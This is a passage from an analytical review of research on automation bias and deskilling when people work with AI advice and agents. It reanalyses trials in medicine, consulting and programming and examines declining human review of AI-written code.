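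Maximising the average outcome can also be a mistake if a single loss could end the process that produces the gains. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, discuss Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. The loss nearly exhausted the firm's capital, and another company later acquired it, so the firm did not have years of small gains ahead in which to recover the money. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. One common alternative is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which could favour a lower degree of automation even when a higher one does better on average.

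Srivastava and Sah derive precise figures from very little evidence. They calculate expected loss by multiplying the probability of a failure, the probability that it leads to harm at the given level of automation, and the severity of the harm. For Knight Capital, they assume a 90% chance of harm and a maximum loss of $500 million, then infer from the actual loss that the software had a 98% chance of failing. But a single loss is not enough to determine how likely it was beforehand. Their estimate that more oversight would have reduced the expected loss by 83% relies on the same 98% figure and on an assumed 15% chance of harm.

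Adding up losses case by case also underestimates the harm when one fault affects many users at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a software failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about 10 hospitals have one on a typical day and can send urgent patients to neighbouring hospitals. If all the hospitals depend on the same central service, they all fail together on one day in 100, on average. The average is 10 hospitals a day either way, but when they all fail together, no neighbouring hospital can help. An experiment that tests one clinician at a time would not measure this part of the loss.

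Finally, the calculation can compare two systems but cannot find the best degree of automation. Srivastava and Sah try to find it with a condition from calculus: automation should increase until the cost saved by a small increase equals the expected harm it adds. Applying this condition requires measuring the size of an increase, but degrees of automation can only be ranked.

The scale runs from 0 to 1 and is set by the highest of three scores: how much authority the system has, how hard it is to override, and how slowly people detect its failures. The authority score has only three possible values, so it cannot increase gradually. A system that acts alone but that people can stop at once gets the same score, 1, as a system that nobody can stop. The break-even rule needs no such scale, but someone has to build and test both systems before applying the rule.

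## People working with AI advice that is right or wrong

Experiments with AI assistants can measure the gain and loss used in the break-even rule if they record how well people perform without AI, with correct AI output and with wrong AI output. Many record only an average across correct and wrong output. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, summarises three randomised trials of physicians using AI. One found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. In another, physicians using AI scored better on patient care but worked more slowly. The third, from 2026, found that AI improved diagnoses whether it gave the first or the second opinion. An average that shows no improvement could mean that the AI made no difference, or that it misled physicians about as often as it helped them.

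Almost all of these experiments compare working with an AI to working without one, so they can show that people handle the AI's errors badly, but not that the harm grows with the degree of automation.

### Gains and losses against unaided work

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians working in dermatology on 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering each question alone, physicians saw an answer from an AI system built on Llama-4 Scout, with the guidelines, textbooks or case reports it cited, and could keep or change their first answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with the AI.

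The published counts are detailed enough to split the 736 decisions by whether the AI was right:

| | Decisions | Correct before seeing the AI's answer | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| AI wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |

Physicians gained 16.1 percentage points when the AI was right and lost 18.5 when it was wrong, so the break-even error rate, below which the AI helps on balance, is 16.1 / (16.1 + 18.5), or about 47%. The AI was wrong 12.5% of the time. The loss estimate comes from only 17 decisions, so the true break-even rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%, but even at 40% the AI would have helped on balance.

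Physicians ended up with 104 more correct answers where the AI was right and 17 fewer where it was wrong. That is a net gain of 87 if every answer is equally important. The benefit would disappear if the harm caused by each answer lost to bad advice were about six times the harm prevented by each answer gained.

Two features of the experiment probably limited the loss. First, the AI's mistakes were its own rather than planted by the researchers, and they tended to fall on questions that the physicians also found harder, so the physicians were more likely to be wrong already and have no correct answer to give up. Second, the physicians committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them readier to defend it. Even so, physicians gave up the correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong.

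Chanda and colleagues also asked the physicians whether the cited sources supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and no source seemed to support it, physicians who had initially been right kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support the AI. Physicians were also much more likely to adopt correct advice when a source seemed to support it (77% versus 34%). However, the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, and physicians already inclined to accept the AI's answer may have been more likely to judge that a source supported it. If the effect is real, physicians who check an answer only against sources the AI selected are in a position somewhat like that of the Boeing pilots, whose false readings came from the same fault that misled the software.

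Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, deliberately put errors in the AI advice. They gave people seven short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the model give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

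Another experiment repeated this with 450 people online, but about half of them earned a bonus for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right.

| Percentage of puzzles solved | No AI | AI right | AI wrong | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 | 25.2 | 14.3 |
| Online, no bonus or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 | 26.1 | 11.7 |
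| Online, bonus and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 | 16.8 | 18.7 |

The two AI columns include puzzles on which people never opened the chat, so they measure the effect of having the AI available. The effect of reading its answer is presumably larger.

Shaw and Nave conclude that bonuses and feedback make people less willing to accept the AI's answers uncritically. With both, people rejected 42% of its wrong answers instead of 20%. But wrong advice lowered their accuracy by no less, compared with working alone, because people working alone had improved even more and so had more correct answers to lose. The drop looks larger with the bonus and feedback (18.7 points against 11.7), but each person online solved only one puzzle without the AI, and a difference of that size could easily be chance.

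The AI in the first experiment was wrong about half the time, yet people who had access to it solved roughly 51% of the puzzles, against 46% for those without. An AI that is wrong half the time can still help people who would be wrong more often on their own. People with the AI were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77 out of 100 compared with 65 among people working alone. Their confidence was not significantly lower if they happened to get more wrong answers from the AI.

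*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) summarises a simulated diagnosis study of 223 healthcare professionals. Wrong AI recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were without help, while correct ones reportedly made them ten times as likely to decide accurately. The tenfold figure must refer to odds, unless the professionals were right less than 10% of the time without help. Multiplying the odds by ten would raise an accuracy of 50% to 91%.

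### Trials without an unaided comparison

Some of the best-designed trials of misleading advice don't test how people perform without advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. A randomly chosen half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

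Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed set. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the flawed cases was about twice the overall gap, or 29 points for the first-choice diagnosis.

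The training evidently did not make the physicians immune to bad advice. But the trial did not measure their unaided performance, so 76% might still be better than they would have done alone. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025) tested access to a language model among 60 similarly trained physicians in Pakistan. Its results can't supply the missing baseline, because random assignment makes groups comparable only within a single trial.

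An influential 2023 study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues has the same gap. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they look. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

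| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are large, but nobody can say how much of each is a loss, because that depends on how many mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own. If a radiologist would have rated half correctly, good suggestions added about 30 percentage points and bad ones took away about 30. If the radiologist would have rated 75% correctly, bad suggestions took away far more than good ones added.

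The lack of a baseline can also inflate counts of automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a study of residents in breast imaging, counts automation bias whenever a resident's answer matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the resident would have made the same mistake without it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) avoids this problem by considering only decisions where the person and the AI initially disagreed. For experiments that did not record people's first answers, it uses a group working without AI to estimate the share who would have disagreed.

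### Who loses most from wrong advice

Experience gave Dratsch's radiologists some protection against wrong AI advice, and a later study suggests that this protection may be stronger. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, reading each scan both with and without AI. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms, such as a harmless variation in an artery's shape.

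Inexperienced readers called 63% of the false-alarm scans unremarkable when they read them alone, but only 23% when the AI had marked an aneurysm. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among the very experienced. Each group made 30 readings per condition and apparently had only three readers, so one expert who resisted the AI's marks could account for much of the difference. In the mammogram study, wrong AI advice did sway very experienced radiologists.

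Less experienced people also tend to gain more from good advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses helped less-experienced physicians with rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased AI responses greatly reduced the gain. A hospital that gives an aid to the staff who will benefit most from it may be giving it to the same people who will follow its wrong advice.

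### A task chosen to defeat the AI

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (working paper 2023, journal version 2026), found a similar pattern of gains among management consultants, but measured the losses on a different task. The study randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write instructions for it.

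Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) describes published results that include large gains on assignments about developing and marketing a new product. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the subtasks and worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% higher. Those who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier assessment improved by 31%, and those in the top half by 11%.

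The other assignment was a brand strategy case. GPT-4 handled the numbers in a spreadsheet correctly but missed a crucial point in the interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received the overview. The overview did not teach consultants when to doubt the AI, and it may have encouraged them to leave more of the analysis to it.

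The researchers picked this case because GPT-4 would get it wrong. In One Useful Thing's *centaurs and cyborgs*, co-author Ethan Mollick recalls that it was hard to find a task that consultants could do reliably and the AI could not. The one they chose exploited the model's blind spots so that its answer would be wrong but convincing. The result therefore shows how much such an error can hurt, but not how often consultants encounter one. The break-even rule also cannot combine the two assignments, because they measured different things. The blind spot was specific to GPT-4, so with a newer model that reads the interviews properly, the same case would become an example of AI helping.

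### Whether people improve on the AI

An employer can also let the AI decide alone, so people working with AI need to be compared with the AI by itself. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Some of that small deficit could be an artefact, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have been raised by chance.

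The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
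|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, someone who knows birds can see that the AI has named the wrong one, but almost anyone would struggle to tell whether it is wrong about a hotel review.

People working with AI did worse on decisions than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.27), but not on creating content such as text or images (+0.19, not significantly different from zero). Most medical diagnosis is a decision. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, reported by Medical Economics in 2026, found that physicians with AI did no better than the AI alone.

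People can fall short of the AI by rejecting good advice as well as by accepting bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode it on 30.5% of all trials, replacing a correct answer on 20.8% and a wrong one on 9.7%. If every override of a wrong answer produced the right one, their accuracy was about 64% (75 − 20.8 + 9.7).

Participants rejected 39% of the AI's wrong answers and 28% of its correct ones. At those rates, letting them override the AI would improve accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 42% of the time. Removing the person would raise average accuracy to 75%, but nobody would catch the remaining errors. That resembles the lumberjack effect, but it follows from arithmetic alone, because no person is left to deal with the failure.

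Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the pooled result is too pessimistic. Linda Onnasch, who co-wrote the 2014 meta-analysis of the lumberjack effect, is among them. They re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had used and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. A typical experiment was one session of about 30 trials with no practice, which gave participants little chance to discover where the AI was weak.

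Combinations of people and AI tended to do better in experiments with feedback (0.12, against −0.17 without), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. None of the papers had varied feedback within an experiment, so tasks that allow feedback may just be easier to do well with AI. Shaw and Nave did vary it, but they introduced the bonus at the same time. Their participants also learned immediately whether they had been right, whereas a physician may learn the true diagnosis weeks later or never. Berger and colleagues accept that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning. Experiments without feedback may therefore be more realistic for some jobs.

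### How often the AI errs, and how convincingly

The frequency of wrong advice in these studies was mostly the experimenters' choice:

| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | The AI's own mistakes |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 25% | Accuracy fixed by the experimenters |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30%, after ten correct suggestions | Simulated AI |
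| Qazi and colleagues | Errors in half of the cases, for one group | Deliberate changes to the AI's recommendations |
| Shaw and Nave | About 50% | Hidden instructions to the AI |

An AI in use may well err less often than one in an experiment where half the advice is wrong. On 2,207 dermatology questions, the system that Chanda and colleagues built was right 93% of the time when it ran on GPT-5, a stronger model than the one their physicians used. The average result of such an experiment is therefore a poor guide to the AI's average effect at work. Separate figures for the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice are more useful, because a hospital can combine them with the error rate of its own AI.

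As with other automation, people may respond worse to rare errors than to the frequent ones in these experiments. But frequent errors can make people suspicious only if they notice them, and Shaw and Nave's participants' confidence stayed steady, which suggests that many didn't notice.

Written cases also make the task artificial. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), most randomised evidence on diagnostic AI comes from fixed patient descriptions, not live consultations. The writer of such a description has already decided which facts matter, and the physician can weigh the AI's answer against them. In a consultation, wrong advice might also stop the physician from asking the question that would have exposed the error.

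How convincing an AI's errors are may matter even more than how often they occur. Shaw and Nave used wrong answers that people find tempting, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues looked for a case where GPT-4 would be persuasively wrong. An AI's natural mistakes are more varied. In the dermatology trial, physicians who had been right abandoned their answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%) when the AI's wrong answer seemed to have a source behind it, and in 2 of 25 (8%) when it did not. A study that used only one of these kinds of error could have reported either figure for the same AI and physicians.

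## Whether the trade-off grows as AI takes over more of a task

Most experiments on wrong AI advice gave the AI one fixed role. That role can grow from summarising evidence to recommending a course of action, then drafting the work, and finally carrying out the whole task by itself as an agent. Under the lumberjack effect, each step should improve results when the AI is right and make people worse at handling its errors.

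Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and a programmer uses AI to find and fix the fault. The server resends payments when the bank replies slowly, but the AI overlooks this in the logs and blames customers who click the payment button twice.

| What the AI does | What the programmer still does | How the error might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises the logs | Finds the cause, then writes, tests and releases a fix | Double clicks do not explain every case, so the programmer returns to the logs |
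| Also recommends disabling the button after one click | Judges the recommendation, then writes, tests and releases the fix | While writing the fix, the programmer comes across the code that resends payments |
| Also drafts the code | Reads the draft, tests it and releases it | The programmer happens to test a slow reply as well as a double click |
| Also tests and releases the code, as an agent | Reads the agent's report | More customers complain |

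Each time the AI takes over another part of the task, the programmer has less reason to look at the evidence that the AI overlooked. But an agent that tests its own code might discover the slow replies by itself, which an AI that only summarises logs could not do.

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, point out that generative AI automates all four stages of a task at once. They consider it an open question whether the lumberjack effect persists, intensifies or changes under these conditions, because researchers established it with trained operators doing narrowly defined tasks. Even the students in those experiments had practised with the system, whereas most chatbot users have had no training.

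### Coding assistants and agents

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared two degrees of automation in programming. Twenty students worked for 40 minutes with each of two tools. GitHub Copilot, an assistant, suggested code and answered questions, but the students had to run and correct the code themselves. OpenHands, an agent, could also edit files, run programs and fix errors without waiting for the students.

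The students solved 60% of their tasks with the agent and 25% with the assistant (p = .02), and they found the agent less mentally demanding. A correct solution took 12.5 minutes of a student's own time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with the assistant. The work finished no sooner with the agent, though, because its running time brought the total to 27.9 minutes. These times are rough because the success rates imply only about 12 correct solutions with the agent and five with the assistant.

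These results fit the first half of the lumberjack effect. There was also a hint of a downside, because 55% of the students said they understood the assistant's output better than the agent's (p = .07). One student said the assistant's bad code and errors had helped them understand the changes.

However, Chen and colleagues did not plant errors and measure how students handled them. They chose tasks that existing agents had not solved, so the students may often have had to correct the agent. The students still did much better with it, which is mildly reassuring, but an overall success rate cannot show whether they handled the agent's errors well or the agent made fewer errors.

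*Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that more automation made results worse. Twenty people used two AI helpers in a spreadsheet program and a design program. One helper tried to automate every request completely, while the other automated only the trivial steps and showed users how to do the rest. People completed more tasks and worked more accurately with the partly automated helper, although full automation saved time on simpler visual tasks.

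The fully automated helper sometimes did the wrong thing, such as colouring a whole spreadsheet instead of a few values, and users then went through slow rounds of trial and error. But this helper also had more opportunities to go wrong, because it attempted complicated requests that the other helper left to the user, and it gave users less guidance on doing the task by hand. The experiment therefore shows that full automation can be a bad design, but not that people cope worse with the same error when more of the task is automated.

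The extra work of correcting a more automated system may also discourage people from trying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

None of these studies gave people the same AI error at different degrees of automation and recorded how many noticed it and how long they took to repair it.

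### Taking the AI away

More researchers have tested what people can do once they no longer have the AI. People might struggle because they have lost track of the work, as when an agent stops halfway through a repair and leaves a programmer with unfamiliar code. They might also lack the skill to do the work. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which experts get worse because they stop practising, from never-skilling, in which novices never learn the skill. Losing track of the work causes trouble immediately, but a lack of skill may cause harm months or years later, on a different task.

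In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with an AI tutor that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI (described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*). The pupils then had to work without help.

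*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a summary of the study, reports that the chatbot improved performance during practice by 48% and the tutor by 127%. If pupils without AI scored 30 out of 100, the chatbot group would score about 44 and the tutor group about 68. After losing access, pupils who had used the chatbot did 17% worse than those who had never had AI. Pupils who had used the tutor largely avoided this loss.

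A chatbot that gives the answer automates more than a tutor that gives a hint. The tutor led to better results once the AI was removed, as the lumberjack effect predicts, but it also led to better results during practice, contrary to the effect. A school choosing between the two would therefore face no trade-off.

The tools differed in more than their degree of automation. Teachers had contributed to the tutor, while PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that pupils copied flawed answers from the chatbot. A chatbot that was always right might have raised practice scores far more without helping pupils learn more.

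The logic puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) varied how much people used the same AI. Participants solved puzzles alone, then with AI help that was cheap, expensive or unavailable, and then alone again. Their average reward rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. This order is consistent with more use leading to less learning, but the difference between cheap help and none was not significant at the usual threshold (one-tailed p just under .10).

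Professionals can also miss out on learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library they had never used. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The programmers who had used the library with AI available scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = .01). They were not significantly faster at the tasks, although all of them finished the second one, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time.

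The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people working without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. If so, people who learn a tool through AI get the least practice in the skill they will need when the AI makes a mistake.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how the programmers used the assistant and sorted 24 of them into six patterns.

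| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

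The AI wrote the code for both the group that averaged 39% and the group that averaged 86%, so the degree of automation was much the same. The higher-scoring group spent about four and a half minutes longer and asked for explanations, which suggests that people can hand over the work and still learn from it. However, the groups were tiny, and people who chose to ask questions may have been better learners anyway.

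Working programmers reported similar changes in a survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026). They said they read documentation less often when they use AI, and that they learn fewer new programming languages or learn them more superficially. Some of this knowledge may no longer be worth having. A programmer who never has to work without AI loses little by forgetting a library's commands, but still needs to recognise when the AI has used the library wrongly.

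The main evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Four Polish centres introduced AI that helps doctors detect polyps, which are growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares 795 examinations done without AI before its introduction with 648 done without it afterwards. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* gives the drop a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

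The 19 doctors were experts who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The article also reports that, once the centres had AI, chance determined which examinations used it, so doctors could not save the easy patients for the examinations without it. But the comparison between the two periods was not randomised. Patients, staffing or workloads might have changed, although the drop remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex.

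The examinations took place over about seven months, so the doctors had used AI for only a few months. That seems a short time for a skill built over thousands of examinations to fade. The doctors may instead have got used to the AI pointing out polyps and searched less carefully without it.

The AI in this study only drew attention to possible polyps, which is a low degree of automation. If it did cause the drop, AI can harm unaided performance even when it does not recommend or carry out actions. The study did not test a more automated version, so it cannot show whether more automation would do more harm.

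None of these studies interrupted people partway through a task that the AI had been handling. They give fairly good evidence that AI can prevent learning and weaker evidence that it can erode existing skill, but they do not test whether people with a more automated AI cope worse when it suddenly stops.

### A company that doubled its code changes

The most detailed workplace evidence against a growing penalty comes from a software company. In June 2025 it set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's merged pull requests (proposed changes that become part of the company's code). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 by the end of the study, when the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to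 AI.

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, though it should have risen if AI had sent many more faulty changes into the product. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code base. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

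A revert happens only if someone notices a fault and decides to undo the whole change. Developers may repair the change with another one instead, and they may not discover a security weakness for years. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired older faults, which would be a benefit of AI, or faults in the new code.

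The number of reverts can also grow when their share of pull requests does not. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, more slowly than pull requests as a whole. The percentage of pull requests that are reverted doesn't measure how many faults reach customers or how much damage each one does, which is what matters to them.

Most importantly for the lumberjack effect, the revert rate does not measure how well people handle a fault. Two companies could revert the same share of changes even if developers found the faults within minutes at one and after weeks at the other. The company's figures show a large gain in routine performance and no obvious rise in failures, but they do not show whether developers became worse at handling failures.

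People did review a smaller share of pull requests. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025. If humans also reviewed 89% of them then, the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

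Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 AI-related code repositories. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, and it was below 30% for people who ran fleets of agents.

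Some of this apparent decline in checking as automation increases predates the agents. The people who later ran fleets of agents had a review rate of only about 50% in early 2024. The gap in review rates between AI and other changes also disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. The people who use AI most may work in projects that review less anyway.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes people had made with AI went through without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code also got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Contributors who know the code poorly are less likely to catch the AI's mistakes, so ideally reviewers would look more closely at their changes.

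### How far the older findings apply to AI

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley argues that AI is likely to worsen the problems seen with earlier automation. Because AI can handle more situations, people may pay less attention and lose more awareness of the situation. They normally compensate by gathering more information when they feel unsure, but they are poor judges of when they need to. A meta-analysis of 37 studies found that people's ratings of their own situation awareness had very little relation to objective measures. The Turkish pupils who used the chatbot also misjudged how much they had learned.

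Fluent language may also remove warning signs of errors. Endsley notes that a chatbot can state true and false claims in the same confident tone and omit the sources that would help a reader tell them apart. Endsley was writing about the ChatGPT of early 2023, which produced false narratives on 80 of 100 topics known for misinformation. Newer models are more accurate, but Endsley's argument implies that greater accuracy would make users less likely to notice the remaining errors.

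The amount of output adds to the difficulty. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) argues that people have moved from producing work to evaluating it, often with little knowledge of the context, and that AI can produce more than they can properly evaluate. The software company fits this description, since its median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

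The effect may also be smaller with AI, because its errors have been frequent enough that few regular users will go years without seeing one, as a pilot might with cockpit automation. Someone who has caught several mistakes has reason to keep checking. But the errors vary, so a lawyer who has learned to look for invented court cases may still miss a misreading of a real one.

People can usually inspect AI output before they use it, whereas a pilot may have only seconds to respond. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a coding agent wrote short functions that were correct, obviously defective, or defective in a way that passed the visible checks. Programmers could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs, and question the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 36 participants, and reports that they were confident while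 missing the hidden defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could expose a particular fault.

Errors also get past people at work. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) cites AI-written code that led to a 13-hour disruption at Amazon's cloud service, and a leading law firm's court filings that referred to invented cases. These failures show that people can miss errors even when they have the chance to inspect the work, but not how often this happens, since people rarely report the errors they catch. Inspection should work best where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A lawyer can look up a cited case in a minute, but checking whether a statistical analysis used the right method may require as much expertise as doing the analysis.

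Unlike an autopilot, a chatbot can also answer questions about its work, which seems to have helped the programmers who asked Shen and Tamkin's assistant to explain its code. But an AI that has misread the payment logs will probably justify its repair with the same misreading, which may make the programmer more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

The remaining argument is that AI can find and repair its own failures. Suppose 5% of AI-written changes contain a serious fault, and an AI reviewer catches 80% of those faults. Then 1% of changes would reach the product with a serious fault. If the reviewer catches only 40%, because it overlooks the same things as the AI that wrote the code, 3% would. AI reviewers might also trust other software too readily, a possibility that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) investigates in AI models that search code for security weaknesses. The software company's steady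 revert rate could mean that automated review works well, but it could also mean that some faults haven't been found yet.

Automatic repair would reduce the number of failures that people have to handle, but it would not make them better at handling the rest. The remaining failures would be those that neither the agent nor the AI reviewer could detect, and the programmer would have had less practice handling failures recently. As with other automation, the total harm could still fall if failures became rare enough.

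These reasons for optimism apply better to drafts than to agents that act on their own. A programmer can take an hour to read a draft of code, and even after release they can often undo the change without understanding what was wrong with it. But if an agent has issued refunds to the wrong customers, restoring the old code will not recover the money.

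## Designs meant to reduce the cost of failure

Automating less is the obvious way to help people recover from failures, but it gives up some of the routine gain. Wickens hopes to avoid that loss through transparency, with displays or explanations that show what the automation is doing, why, and on what data. If people handle failures badly because they have lost track of the situation, such displays could restore their ability to handle them without reducing the routine gain, which Wickens calls a possible "free lunch".

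To test this hope, researchers have to measure what people do when the automation is wrong. If an aid is right nine times in ten and a new display makes people more willing to accept its advice, their average accuracy will probably rise even if they accept more of its mistakes.

### An altitude display for air traffic controllers

*Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display* (Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports further results from the air traffic experiment in which an aid that had always been right recommended a manoeuvre towards a third aircraft. Controllers normally watch a radar screen that shows traffic from above, which makes it hard to picture climbs and descents. Half the participants also had a side view showing the aircraft's altitudes and the aid's recommended manoeuvre.

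While the aid was correct, it improved people's conflict resolution by 13.7% compared with working by hand and lowered their workload by 46.4%. Performance dropped sharply at the first failure, but Trapsilawati and colleagues report that the awareness supported by the side view reduced the drop by 30%. The side view also reduced workload and, according to Wickens, slightly improved routine performance.

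The 30% could be a share of the lost performance or a gain in percentage points. Suppose success without the side view fell from 90% to 50% at the first failure. With the side view, success would be 62% if it recovered 30% of the loss, or 80% if it added 30 percentage points. Wickens describes the reduction in the loss as large, which fits the higher figure better.

The experimenters also measured situation awareness by asking questions about the traffic, such as how high one flight was relative to another. People with the side view gave better answers whether or not the aid was fully reliable. The improvement was larger with a fully reliable aid, when people needed the improvement least.

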